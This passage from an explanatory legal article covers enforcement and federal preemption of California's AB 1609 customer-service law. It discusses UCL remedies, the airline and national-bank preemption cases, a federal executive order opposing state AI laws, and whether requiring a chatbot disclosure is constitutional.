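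Even a successful suit would recover little money. According to *Rose*, private plaintiffs can get only court orders and restitution, which returns money the company took. They can't get damages or the Act's penalties, and the UCL doesn't provide for attorney's fees, though another California law sometimes does when a case benefits the public. Many companies' terms also require customers to arbitrate disputes individually. The subscriber might recover $90, so the suits most worth bringing are those that ask a court to make the company change its practices.

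### Airlines, banks and federal action against state AI laws

Airlines have the strongest argument that federal law overrides AB 1609, because of the Airline Deregulation Act. In 2016 a California appeals court relied on that act to throw out the state attorney general's suit against Delta Air Lines over the lack of a privacy policy in its app. If a rule about an app's privacy policy is too closely related to airline services for the state to enforce, a rule about answering passengers probably is too.

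Federal courts in California read "services" more narrowly. In a 2016 case about check-in kiosks that blind passengers couldn't use, the region's federal appeals court held that the kiosks were not a "service", but it still rejected the claims because federal rules already covered the subject. Airlines could also argue that federal rules already cover the subject of AB 1609. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires airlines to give passengers free access to live agents around the clock, by phone, chat or text. It doesn't set a 15-minute limit, so an airline could comply with both laws, but a court might decide that Congress wanted a single national rule.

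Banks have a weaker case. Federal law generally overrides a state consumer law for a national bank (one with a federal charter) only if the state law prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of the bank's powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to decide this by comparing the state law with those in its earlier cases. Having to answer the phone or make an appointment doesn't seem to interfere much with taking deposits or lending money.

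Evidence against national banks is harder to get. Under *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), a state's attorney general can sue a national bank for breaking a valid state law but can't use the office's own subpoenas to inspect the bank first. The case would have to rest on complaints and test calls until a court orders the bank to hand over its records.

The federal government has also opposed state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to convince a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, or Congress would have to override it.

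Most of AB 1609 isn't about AI. Its time limits apply even to companies that have never used a chatbot, so a federal ban on state AI laws might not affect those limits. The rules on chatbots that pass for people are more vulnerable to challenge. The order singles out laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, but courts usually let states require short factual notices in commerce, and "You are chatting with an AI" is short and factual.
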